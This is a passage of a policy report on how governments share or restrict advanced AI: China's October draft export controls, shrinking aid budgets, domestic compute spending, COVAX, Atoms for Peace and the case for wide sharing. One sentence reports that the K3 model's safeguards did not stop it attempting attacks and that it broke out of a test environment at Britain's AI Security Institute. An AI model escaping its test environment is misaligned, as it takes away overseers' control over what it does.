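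### Proposals and private talks

China's reluctance to share its best models became visible in spring 2026. In April the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved to Singapore.

In May legal experts discussed open-source AI at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three levels of control:

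- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file details with a regulator.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to substantive export controls.
- Core technology with a bearing on national security would normally stay closed, or be opened only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, has proposed a list of models that developers would be barred from publishing, such as any whose weights could help make biological or chemical weapons. These academic proposals were not binding. On 27 July, the day K3's weights were released, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster explained tiered control to a general audience, which suggests that the idea had some official support.

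Reuters reported in July that Commerce Ministry officials had meanwhile held private talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open (The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*). One source said the officials had also talked about making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under national security law. Two of the sources said the Chinese authorities feared that Washington might use Mythos against China.

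The Financial Times added on 21 July that the ministry had asked companies about restricting foreigners' downloads of model weights, according to The Business Times' *China considers tighter export controls on AI models and chips* (2026). Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and the ministry did not comment. But the Financial Times correctly reported that new controls might appear in the next revision of China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports.

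### The October draft

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and of science and technology published a draft revision of that catalogue. It would add 23 AI technologies, prohibiting the export of six and requiring a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The export ban would cover AI that writes malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Tools that help find software vulnerabilities would need an export licence.

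A licence would also be needed for the core technology of the strongest general models, including their weights, source code and architecture. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would fall into this category if it met any of three conditions: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least two trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), or a place in the world's top ten for certain capabilities.

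The first condition would have no immediate effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports estimates that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Parameter count is a better guide to Chinese models, because developers short of compute often build very large models that use only a small share of their parameters for each task. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 already exceed two trillion parameters. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion.

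The top-ten condition is vague. It covers usage, safety and training efficiency as well as overall performance, so a model could qualify by being popular, and it does not specify whose rankings count.

The effect on a covered model would depend on how it goes abroad. The ministry's answers to reporters on 16 October set out the main cases:

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
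|---|---|
| Hosted access through an API, app or website | No export licence |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |
| A new open-weight release | Automatic licence |
| A copy on the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| A copy on other computers abroad | Ordinary licence |

The American order of June 2026 covered hosted access, which the Chinese draft does not cover. Unlike American law, the draft would require developers to obtain a licence before publishing a covered model's weights. The ministry says that companies with an automatic licence could export almost as soon as they report the export. But every such release would still pass through a system that the government could later tighten.

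The draft is milder than Chen's proposal, which would require a frontier model to pass a security assessment before release. It is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Ministry's reaction to the Biden administration's rule on model weights. In January 2025 a spokesperson called that rule a misuse of export controls and an overextension of national security (People's Daily Online's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025)). Beijing now justifies its own controls with reasons similar to the Biden administration's, though it promises far easier terms for open models.

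#### What is already in force

One part of the October announcement took effect at once, requiring companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before they export any of the listed technologies. The requirement also applies to exports already under way. It covers sales of technology to foreign owners and licences for foreign use. Open publication is not among the examples, but it seems to count as an export in practice. A state media account said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

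The licences and prohibitions are still in draft. The comment period ended on 15 November, and the ministry does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models quickly, since technology that is already public would not be covered by the controls.

Chinese developers have already begun to adjust. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro (Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights. That could be a response to the proposed ban, but Alibaba had also withheld the weights of its best model earlier in the year, apparently for commercial reasons.

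### Safe enough, or too far behind to refuse

Beijing may allow open releases because it judges the present models safe enough. Webster thinks officials are confident that they can control the internet at home, where dissidents would struggle to reach many people without being traced. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also take millions of dollars of hardware. An analysis by the American and British governments rated the best Chinese models well behind the best American ones at cyberattacks.

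Officials may instead see real dangers but accept them because China is behind and needs the users, goodwill and outside help that openness brings. They have had some warning. The same analysis found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and K3 broke out of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. Open releases continued after each of these findings.

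The explanations overlap, since China's models look safe to release partly because China is behind the United States. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing weights changed little, since most people lack the compute to threaten China with them and the United States already has stronger models. Webster adds that a country slightly behind can expect the leader to encounter new dangers first, so it has time to stop a release. China would lose both advantages if its models took the lead, so either explanation predicts that it would control the most dangerous ones more tightly.

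The predictions differ for a leading model that is not especially dangerous. Suppose a Chinese company built the world's best model for translation and office work, and had removed most of its ability to help with hacking or weapons. If Beijing's concern is safety, the company could still publish the weights. If Beijing sees openness mainly as a way to catch up, it would have less reason to allow this, because China's lead would make the weights more useful to foreign rivals and leave China with less to gain from sharing them.

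China's past export controls favour the second prediction. ChinaTalk notes that recent additions to the catalogue have mostly covered rare earths, magnets and batteries, where China dominates production and so has leverage. The top-ten condition in the October draft also applies to successful models whether or not they are dangerous. But the draft bans outright only sensitive data and uses such as cyberattacks, and Chinese companies have reduced their models' hacking abilities while still behind their American competitors. Fear of misuse seems to explain those limits, while China's position behind the United States better explains the generous terms for other open models. If a Chinese model takes the lead, the prediction can be tested by seeing whether its developer still gets an automatic licence to publish the weights.

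## The case for spending public money at home first

Foreigners who download a Chinese model still need computers to run it, and American companies charge for most use of their best models. Even a government that trusted every foreign user could have good reasons not to pay these costs for them.

The most basic reason to spend public money at home first is that governments answer to their own voters. A minister who spends British taxes on AI access in Malawi has to justify it to people in Britain. They may approve of helping people abroad and still ask why the money should buy AI instead of medicine, or why a school in Lilongwe should get a paid AI tutor before a school in Leeds.

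Delaying aid for AI access also does less harm than delaying most other kinds of aid, such as malaria treatment, where a patient who waits a year may die. Prices for a given level of AI capability have been falling quickly, so a donor that waits a year can probably buy the same access for less.

### Aid budgets are shrinking

Access programmes for poorer countries would normally draw on development aid, which donors cut by a record amount in 2025. Aid from the main donor countries fell 23.1 per cent from 2024, adjusted for inflation, to $174.3 billion, or 0.26 per cent of their combined national income, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026).

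The United States accounted for about three-quarters of the fall. It closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and its aid dropped by 56.9 per cent, according to IISD's *ODA in historic decline*. Germany became the largest donor for the first time, with $29.1 billion.

The OECD's latest outlook, *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (June 2026), projects that aid will fall by a further 6.9 per cent in 2026, to $152 billion, the lowest level since 2014. The $152 billion is in 2024 prices and uses a different measure of aid, so it is not directly comparable with the $174.3 billion. By 2028 the OECD expects aid to be 9.9 per cent below its 2025 level.

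Even this forecast may be optimistic, because few donors have published plans for 2027 and 2028, and the OECD assumes that the rest will keep giving the same share of national income. Devpolicy Blog's *The confederacy of cutters* notes that the OECD's forecast a year earlier was too high, and predicts that aid in 2028 will be about 40 per cent below its 2023 peak.

Donors have chosen these cuts. The OECD calculates that if they had held aid at its 2025 share of national income, it would have grown by 1.4 per cent in 2026. The OECD attributes the decline to pressure on public finances, rising defence spending and a wish to put domestic priorities first. Some donors chose differently, such as Spain, which increased its aid by 10.7 per cent in 2025.

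In February 2025 the British government said it would cut aid to 0.3 per cent of national income by 2027 to pay for more defence. *UK aid spending to 2029*, a report by ICAI, Britain's official aid watchdog, shows aid falling from £15.3 billion in 2023 to a planned £8.8 billion in 2027–28. About a fifth of that £8.8 billion will probably be spent in Britain on supporting newly arrived refugees, which the government counts as aid.

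Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026, and Hill (2026), in *Little Britain or Great Britain?*, left open whether the cuts would go ahead. In late November, a minister was still referring MPs to the spending plans that Starmer's government had published in March (UK Parliament, *Development Aid*, 2026).

### What AI access would compete with

Health and food programmes are losing money at the same time. The OECD projects these changes between 2024 and 2026:

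- Health aid falls by 29 to 46 per cent, or $5–8 billion.
- Aid for malaria control falls by up to 59.6 per cent.
- Food aid falls by 44.5 per cent, or $2.6 billion.
- Health aid falls by 46.6 per cent in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 53.5 per cent in Uganda, both of which had Ebola outbreaks when the OECD published its figures.

For these estimates, the OECD mostly assumed that each donor would divide its smaller budget among sectors as it did in 2024, so health funding will fall by less than estimated if donors protect it.

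Britain's choices are firmer. According to *FCDO sets out detail on overseas aid cuts* (Dunton, 2026), it will stop contributing to the Global Polio Eradication Initiative and to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks. ICAI lists 11 longstanding partner countries whose direct British aid will fall to £5 million a year each by 2028–29. One is Malawi, where three-quarters of people live on less than $3 a day and about half eat less than the minimum number of calories.

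At $20 a month, the price of ChatGPT Plus in early 2025, £5 million would buy a year's subscription for fewer than 30,000 people. An official proposing this would have to show that it would help Malawians more than any other use of the money. The government intends the £5 million to support partnerships based on British expertise, and advice on using AI would fit that purpose better than subscriptions.

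### Subsidies that end up with AI companies

A subsidised subscription is also a payment to the company that sells it. If the German government bought ChatGPT accounts for Kenyan nurses, German taxpayers could fairly ask why their aid budget was adding to the revenue of OpenAI, an American company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

The company's profit from the payment depends on the cost of serving each user. If it charges the donor $20 a month for an account that costs $5 to run, three-quarters of the aid is margin. The company may also gain customers who keep paying after the aid stops.

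Canada's AI Compute Access Fund favours domestic suppliers. It helps small and medium-sized businesses rent computing power, paying up to 80 per cent of the cost if the supplier is Canadian-owned and up to 50 per cent otherwise, according to BetaKit's *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs*. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, said this would encourage investment in computing that Canadians own and run. The fund serves Canadian businesses, so it is only indirect evidence of how a donor would view paying for foreigners' AI subscriptions.

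A donor can reduce the problem by negotiating a price close to cost, or by paying for computers that run open-weight models. Paying for computers still sends money abroad, mostly to chipmakers, but it doesn't tie the recipient to one AI company. The objection is weak in the United States, where the money would go to domestic companies. The American AI Exports Program openly promotes their sales.

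### Public money for computing at home

Britain and Canada have cut aid while increasing public spending on compute. Much of what politicians announce as national AI investment is private money, however, and counting it would greatly exaggerate what governments spend. The main commitments are:

| Commitment | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of Britain's AI Research Resource | £250 million | Government |
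| British national AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | Government |
| Computing capacity in Canada's 2025 budget | C$925.6 million over five years | Government |
| Canada's AI Compute Access Fund | C$1 billion | Government, with businesses paying part of each bill |
| Bell Canada's planned data centres in Saskatchewan | C$52.5 billion | Private investors |

The AI Research Resource is a group of supercomputers for universities, companies and public bodies, starting with machines in Cambridge and Bristol. In 2025 the UK government pledged more than £1 billion to expand it to twenty times its size by 2030, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). The £750 million supercomputer comes from *A decisive shift to power British AI*, a June 2026 plan by the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology that also sets aside part of the money for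 chips from start-ups. The two pledges may overlap, so adding them could count some money twice.

More recent British spending has gone mostly to security. techUK's *Budget Bytes* puts the government's autumn 2026 AI package at over £700 million, of which more than £415 million is for work such as biosecurity and cyber defence. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give Britain up to £200 million in credits and model access for the biosecurity programme, the kind of help that poorer countries want from donors.

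Canada's 2025 budget cut aid by C$2.7 billion over four years, according to The Logic's *Budget shows what Carney’s big promises will cost*, and committed C$925.6 million to computing, according to the law firm Miller Thomson. The computing money probably did not come from the aid cut, because The Dais' *Reflections on Canada’s 2025 federal budget* found that almost 90 per cent of the budget's direct AI funding was not new. Most of it came from C$800 million that the government had announced for public computing in 2024, before it cut aid.

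The 2026 budget relies more on private investors. According to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026), it plans 500 megawatts of computing capacity for Canadian AI companies, using backstops (promises to cover some losses) and agreements to buy part of the output. Both measures put public money at risk, though the government may not have to spend it.

Demand at home makes it harder to justify paying for computing for other countries. Solomon said that Canada had expected a couple of hundred applications to the AI Compute Access Fund and received 1,500. By November 2026 the fund had supported 89 companies. A minister who turned away hundreds of Canadian businesses would find it awkward to announce a similar fund for foreign ones.

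Governments are more willing to share computing when they get something back. Canada has joined the European Union's supercomputing network, which lets Canadian researchers and businesses apply to use JUPITER, a powerful machine in Germany. Solomon told BetaKit that Canada's own planned supercomputer could later join the network. A country without a supercomputer has less to offer in return.

### Voters, jobs and data centres

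It is less clear that voters are demanding these priorities. Three-quarters of Swiss people oppose further cuts to aid, according to an ETH Zurich survey cited in Watson's *Auch die Schweiz reduziert ihren Beitrag zur Entwicklungshilfe*. Switzerland still reduced its aid from 0.49 to 0.46 per cent of national income in 2025. This is one survey in one country, and people who oppose aid cuts may not want aid spent on AI. But it suggests that a government can cut aid without public demand for the cuts.

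Worries about jobs have influenced AI spending at home. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the Chancellor, John Healey, said he shared working people's concerns, and the government promised £10 million a year to study how AI will change employment. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave a second reason for spending at home: "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas."

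Neither of them mentioned access for poorer countries. These statements do not show that people who fear losing their jobs to AI will be reluctant to pay for its spread abroad, particularly if it helps foreign competitors, though that is a reasonable inference.

#### The November votes in the United States

On 3 November 2026, American voters in ten states voted on 41 local measures on data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments.

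Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that supported them, but only five of the 27 were complete bans. Twelve were partial bans, some of which applied only to large sites, and three were six-month pauses. Nine of the 40 votes were on non-binding questions.

Voters worried mainly about the local effects of data centres, namely their noise and their use of water, electricity and land, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71 per cent of people in Ohio favoured a temporary ban on new data centres.

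The issue also mattered beyond these towns. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The same article mentions a pre-election poll in Wisconsin that found strong opposition to data centres, though respondents ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

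None of the measures Bonatesta describes concerned foreigners' use of AI, so any link to access programmes is an inference. If residents will not accept a data centre that serves American customers, they are unlikely to welcome one that uses their electricity to serve subsidised customers in Africa. Local opposition could also make computing power scarcer, and politicians would then find it harder to give any away.

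The votes are an even more direct problem for governments that want to build at home, because a data centre's noise and water use bother its neighbours whoever its customers are. Someone who opposes a site in Ohio on those grounds has no obvious reason to object to American aid for one in Kenya, except its cost.

### The COVAX precedent

COVAX, the international scheme for sharing Covid-19 vaccines, shows what can happen when rich countries put their own citizens first. Four global health organisations, including the World Health Organization and the vaccine alliance Gavi, ran it. It launched in April 2020 and pooled money from donors and participating countries to buy and distribute vaccines.

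In early 2021 COVAX said it was on track to deliver at least 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of the year, including at least 1.3 billion to 92 poorer economies, according to *Public health round-up*. It delivered 957 million, less than half of the 2 billion, according to *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity*.

COVAX served its poorer members better than that suggests. About 833 million of the doses went to low- and middle-income countries. Itad, one of the firms that evaluated the scheme, concludes that this came very close to a target of 950 million, but it was only about 64 per cent of the 1.3 billion announced in early 2021.

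#### Why COVAX fell short

COVAX's first problem was that it had no funding when it began. It spent several months designing the scheme and raising money while richer governments were already signing contracts. Gavi (2022) argues that this put COVAX behind them in the queue for vaccines. Gavi helped to run COVAX and had an interest in blaming donors, but the order of events supports its account.

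Rich countries' advance purchases of vaccines were the second cause of the shortfall. These countries reserved large quantities before anyone knew which vaccines would work, and manufacturers served their earlier customers first. *COVAX and COVID‐19 Vaccine Inequity* describes these deals as the main cause. By December 2021, people around the world had received 9.72 billion doses, but low-income countries had received 73 million, less than 1 per cent of the total.

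Export limits then cut off much of what COVAX had bought. Nearly three-quarters of its early supply came from one Indian manufacturer. When a huge wave of infections hit India in March 2021, the government banned vaccine exports, which left COVAX 90 million doses short, according to *Outlook of pandemic preparedness in a post-COVID-19 world*. Some critics also blame patents, which limited who could make the vaccines.

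These problems made one another worse. If COVAX had had money at the start, it could have ordered earlier and from more manufacturers, and India's export ban would have hurt it less. But money alone would not have protected it from a government that blocked vaccine exports.

#### What the precedent means for AI

The experience of COVAX, the global vaccine-sharing programme, supports the prediction that governments will look after their own citizens first when something is scarce. Governments did so with vaccines even though vaccinating foreigners could help to end the pandemic for everyone. Donors have a weaker selfish reason to pay for other countries' access to AI, so they may well be less generous.

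COVAX eventually delivered almost 1.8 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses to poorer countries and supplied 74 per cent of all doses in low-income countries, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025). This record does not support the claim that such schemes waste money. Timing was a bigger weakness, since by 2022 vaccines were plentiful and demand was starting to fall.

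Compute is the part of AI most like vaccines. A chip processing a Canadian's request cannot process a Malawian's at the same moment, just as two people cannot use the same dose. Rich customers who reserve computing capacity years ahead can therefore leave latecomers short, as rich governments did with vaccines. Published weights are much less like vaccines, because any number of countries can copy them without leaving less for others.

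### Whether the sums are too small to matter

Supporters of access programmes can reply that the cost is trivial, and that a government that says it cannot afford to contribute is making an excuse. NATO's members spent $1.4 trillion on defence in 2025, according to Reuters' *Wealthy nations slashed development aid in 2025 for second year in row*. Meeting the UN's $3 billion target for AI in developing countries in a single year would cost donors about 0.2 per cent of that amount.

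Aid officials have to weigh AI access against other aid, not against military spending, and $3 billion is a significant sum in an aid budget. It is about 2 per cent of the aid that the OECD projects for 2026, and more than the $2.6 billion that food aid is losing. The British government has fixed its aid budgets in cash until 2028–29 and will not adjust them automatically if the economy grows faster than expected. If the Foreign Office pays for AI subscriptions from its allocation, it has to take the money from another aid programme.

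This reply is less conclusive than it was a few years ago. The British government used to treat its aid target as both a minimum and a maximum, so when another department spent more on aid, the Foreign Office had to spend less. The Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI) reports that the government ended this arrangement in its 2025 spending review. The department responsible for science could now pay for other countries' access to AI without forcing the Foreign Office to cut a health programme, although the project would compete for funds with domestic supercomputers and research grants.

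Ministers could also increase the aid budget. The Center for Global Development's *Will the UK Miss Its Much-Reduced Aid Target?* calculates that Britain is on course to fall £412 million short of its aid target of 0.3 per cent of national income in 2027. The government could spend that much on AI access without exceeding its target. But supporters of polio eradication and pandemic preparedness, which Britain has stopped funding, would have a strong claim to the same money.

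## The case for sharing AI widely

The security and budget objections leave open whether a rich state owes other countries a share of AI's benefits. Advocates of wide sharing appeal to fairness, to recipients' control over their own technology, or to the leading states' own interests. These arguments support different policies. For example, access to an American model over the internet can give a country cheap medical advice without making it technologically independent.

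### Fairness and development

The UN's AI Advisory Body, among others, wants AI to help reduce poverty. Dennis and colleagues report that nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and that on current trends 590 million still will in 2030. AI could raise productivity and improve public services in poor countries, but the gains may reach rich countries first. Automation could also erode the advantage poor countries now have in cheap labour for work such as sewing clothes or answering calls.

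*The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) makes the fullest moral argument for sharing AI widely and contrasts two earlier inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women died in births that the forceps could have made safer. Volvo, whose engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt in 1959, let other carmakers use the design for free.

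Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They give five reasons:

- **Human rights.** People have a claim to a technology when they need it to secure basic goods such as health and education. This claim lapses once those needs are met.
- **Beneficence.** Anyone who can do a great deal of good at little cost to themselves ought to do it.
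- **Luck of birth.** A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Nobody deserves that difference, and technology can reduce it.
- **Shared knowledge.** AI developers profit from centuries of other people's research and from public data, so they owe something back.
- **Global economic rules.** Rich countries and companies benefit from trade and investment rules that hold poorer countries back, and so share a duty to put this right.

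The obvious objection to the second reason is that frontier models are very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that the cost is small relative to the possible gains, though they acknowledge that the absolute cost matters under some moral theories. They also accept that inventors may deserve a larger share of the benefits than others, but deny that inventors have a right to keep them all.

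Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing technology instead of money because technology can avoid the conditions and delays that come with aid, and because rich countries are not transferring enough money anyway. The second reason is more persuasive for an AI company, which controls the technology, than for a government, which could spend the same money on malaria treatment.

Markets may also provide much of the access to AI without subsidies. Dennis and colleagues note that the main AI applications were already available in most countries by early 2025. But they estimate that about a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, so these people could not reliably use even a free application.

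The fairness argument doesn't entitle anyone to a particular model. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept restrictions on technology that could do serious harm, and say that developers can provide the benefits through safer tools, services or money. The argument therefore counts more against refusing to pay for AI access than against refusing to share a model. The US government could withhold its best hacking model and still meet much of its obligation under this argument by paying for a health service that uses a safer one.

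### Recipients' control over their own technology

Some advocates care more about who controls AI than about who can use it. Dennis and colleagues call this aim technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue foreign control. UN bodies have reason to support it because the UN already recognises Indigenous peoples' right to self-determination. India's government has made building its own applications on open models a core part of its AI programme.

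Supporters of self-determination worry that hospitals, schools and tax offices in poorer countries will come to rely on AI that a few foreign states control. Those states could then demand political concessions, as countries that control oil supplies sometimes do. Hosted access does not remove this risk, so these supporters tend to ask for computing power, training for local engineers and models that those engineers can alter.

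They also want a say in the rules. A UN report looked at seven major international initiatives on AI governance outside the UN. The G7 countries were parties to all seven, and 118 countries were parties to none.

This aim conflicts with the security case more directly than fairness does. Monitoring, usage limits and the power to cut off access reassure a supplier but reduce the recipient's control.

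### What leading states could gain

A leading state may also share AI because it expects something in return. Trump administration officials have promoted American AI abroad as a way to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets, while China lists "shared benefits" among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. Both countries could gain customers and diplomatic support. The United States, for example, needs other countries' help to enforce its export controls on chips.

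Sharing AI can also make the country that shares it safer. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States gives other governments, including China's, data on objects in orbit to prevent satellite collisions. AI that helps foreign hospitals repair their software could similarly protect Americans.

In the most ambitious version of this case, a leading state could offer models, computing power or money to countries that adopt safety rules or limit their own AI development. A country that expects a share of the gains would have less reason to take risks in a race to build its own frontier model. But in some models of competition, sharing technology can make a lagging country more likely to race, because it has a better chance of winning once it is close to the leader.

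Self-interest is also an unreliable basis for helping the poorest countries. A state that shares AI to gain influence will favour countries with large markets, scarce minerals or important votes, which may not be the countries that need help most.

### Benefit sharing and power sharing

Some analysts of these trades distinguish benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient roughly unchanged, and normally includes money, medical technology and monitored access to a model. Power sharing makes the recipient significantly stronger relative to the giver, for instance by giving it a frontier model's weights or a veto over the release of new models. The boundary is blurred because a large enough payment also shifts power if the giver cannot take it back.

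Leading states prefer benefit sharing, but it may not win many concessions from other countries. Suppose the United States offers another country free hosted access to American models, which the country values at 10, if it closes its frontier AI programme, which it values at 6. Once the programme has closed and its engineers have left, losing the access would leave the country with nothing. If p is the probability that the United States keeps its promise, the offer is worth 10p, and the country should accept only if p is above 0.6.

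After the sudden cut-off of June 2026, a foreign government might put p at 0.5. The United States would then have to make the access worth more than 12 to get a deal. It could instead offer the weights, which it could not take back, but that would be power sharing. Because the giver can withdraw hosted access, it is attractive to offer but a poor return for a concession that cannot be undone.

Cheap benefits can still secure small or reversible concessions. A country that agrees to inspect shipments for smuggled chips can stop inspecting if its access ends, so it risks little by trusting the offer. Larger deals could proceed in stages, with each side taking reversible steps. Another drawback of paying states to give up AI programmes is that other states could start programmes in order to be paid to end them.

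### Whether sharing deepens dependence

Critics of sharing AI on the giver's terms say it may leave recipients weaker. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that competition between the United States and China is turning AI benefit sharing into a tool of influence, much like foreign aid. They say the countries of the "Global Majority", those outside the rich West where most people live, must increasingly choose between American and Chinese suppliers and have little say in the terms.

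Wiaterek and Snoeij give two precedents. Under several health agreements, countries provide genetic material for research but usually don't get a fair share of the resulting products, such as those used against pandemics. The UN has also called for space exploration to benefit all humankind, but most countries have gained little from space technology and depend on the politics of the major powers.

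The terms of a contract can make a country dependent on its AI provider. Dennis and colleagues warn that the provider could forbid the country to use other cloud services or develop competing models. A leading state could also restrict a technology that would have spread through ordinary trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions.

Wiaterek and Snoeij's main answer is that recipients should use the bargaining power they already have. India was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote, so it could ask for help building its own systems as well as access to American ones. They suggest that smaller countries could seek similar terms through regional alliances, though they present this as a question for research. Dennis and colleagues also call for ways to hold givers to their promises and to involve recipients in designing the programmes.

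The criticism is stronger against exclusive contracts than against subsidised access itself. A country that refuses an American subsidy will probably still use American AI and pay full price. China's open models also give recipients an alternative, if they can run the models and have kept the right to switch.

### The precedent of Atoms for Peace

The United States has tried before to trade access to a technology for restraint. On 8 December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN that nuclear powers give weapons-grade uranium and other materials to a new international agency, which would share them with other countries for peaceful uses such as agriculture, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Age Timeline* (1993). In the bargain that followed, as Hatz describes it in *Lessons for AI Governance from Atoms for Peace*, countries would receive peaceful nuclear technology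 and expertise in return for accepting international oversight and limits on weapons development.

The agency became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Its statute required it to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help did not serve any military purpose. Its safeguards, the inspections and other checks it uses for this, were modest at first. Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the first rules covered only research reactors and small power reactors. Supplier countries also made direct deals on their own terms, some requiring very little inspection.

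#### How foreign help contributed to India's bomb

Under one such deal, Canada supplied India with the CIRUS research reactor, which began operating in 1960. *Exporting Disaster*, a critical history of Canada's reactor exports, reports that Canada paid $9.5 million of the roughly $17 million cost as foreign aid. The design came from a Canadian reactor built to make plutonium for American nuclear weapons. The United States supplied the heavy water that CIRUS needed to run.

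India promised in 1956 to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, according to a US diplomatic cable (Schneider, 1974, *Indian Nuclear Explosion*). But India maintained that these could include nuclear explosions. American officials objected to this reading in November 1970 (Firstpost, *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s*). By then the reactor had been running for a decade.

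India tested a nuclear device on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) says the plutonium came from fuel used in the CIRUS reactor and attributes this to lax safeguards covering both the reactor and its heavy water. Canada's nuclear regulator had concluded in 1972 that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass off the loss as scrap.

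Refusing to help might not have stopped India, because other countries were willing to sell. In 1963 France offered it reactors with no safeguards. India chose American reactors with partial safeguards because the US Export-Import Bank offered a favourable loan, according to the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington. Public money therefore secured some inspection, which would have been lost if the US had refused to help.

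#### What the bargain achieved

After India's nuclear test, the US Central Intelligence Agency predicted that ten more countries had the potential and incentive to build nuclear weapons. Only North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa did, and South Africa later dismantled its weapons, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

Atoms for Peace deserves only part of the credit for nuclear restraint. It helped create the IAEA and a habit of nuclear cooperation, but Hatz finds that it also sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases. Much of the restraint came later, through American security guarantees and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. India never joined the treaty, which requires members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

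Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine later gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory in return for economic and security assistance. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. A government asked to give up its AI programme in return for similar promises would have reason to doubt that they would last.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

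Researchers often draw lessons for AI from nuclear policy, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that do so. But for several reasons, a bargain like Atoms for Peace would be harder to strike for AI.

AI has no clear equivalent of weapons-grade uranium. The same improvements that make a model better at programming can also make it better at hacking, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* argues in response that states also had to negotiate the line between peaceful and dangerous nuclear technology. India's "peaceful" nuclear explosion supports this argument. But inspectors can measure how enriched a uranium sample is, while tests of a model may miss some of its abilities.

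Models are also much easier to copy than uranium. Inspectors can detect stolen plutonium because there is less left to count, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact. Belfield answers that building a frontier model is a very physical process. He expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need tens of millions of chips and as much power as a city of a million people. Many steps in the AI supply chain also involve only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment. His argument is convincing for training new models, but these physical constraints do little to control copies of finished ones.

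Competition makes it harder to promise restraint. Hatz argues that the United States could use its large nuclear lead to make commitments in the 1950s, but today's AI developers fear that any delay will help their rivals. AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology, so a limit on general-purpose models would affect far more businesses than a limit on enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* objects that the nuclear comparison puts too much emphasis on weapons and too little on AI's economic potential.

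Hatz proposes restricting dangerous abilities instead of the technology as a whole. Under "if-then commitments", developers could continue until tests found an ability they had agreed in advance was too dangerous without stronger safeguards. The agreement would have to define those abilities precisely before anyone received access, which India's suppliers did not do with the word "peaceful".

### Institutions that could offer safer access

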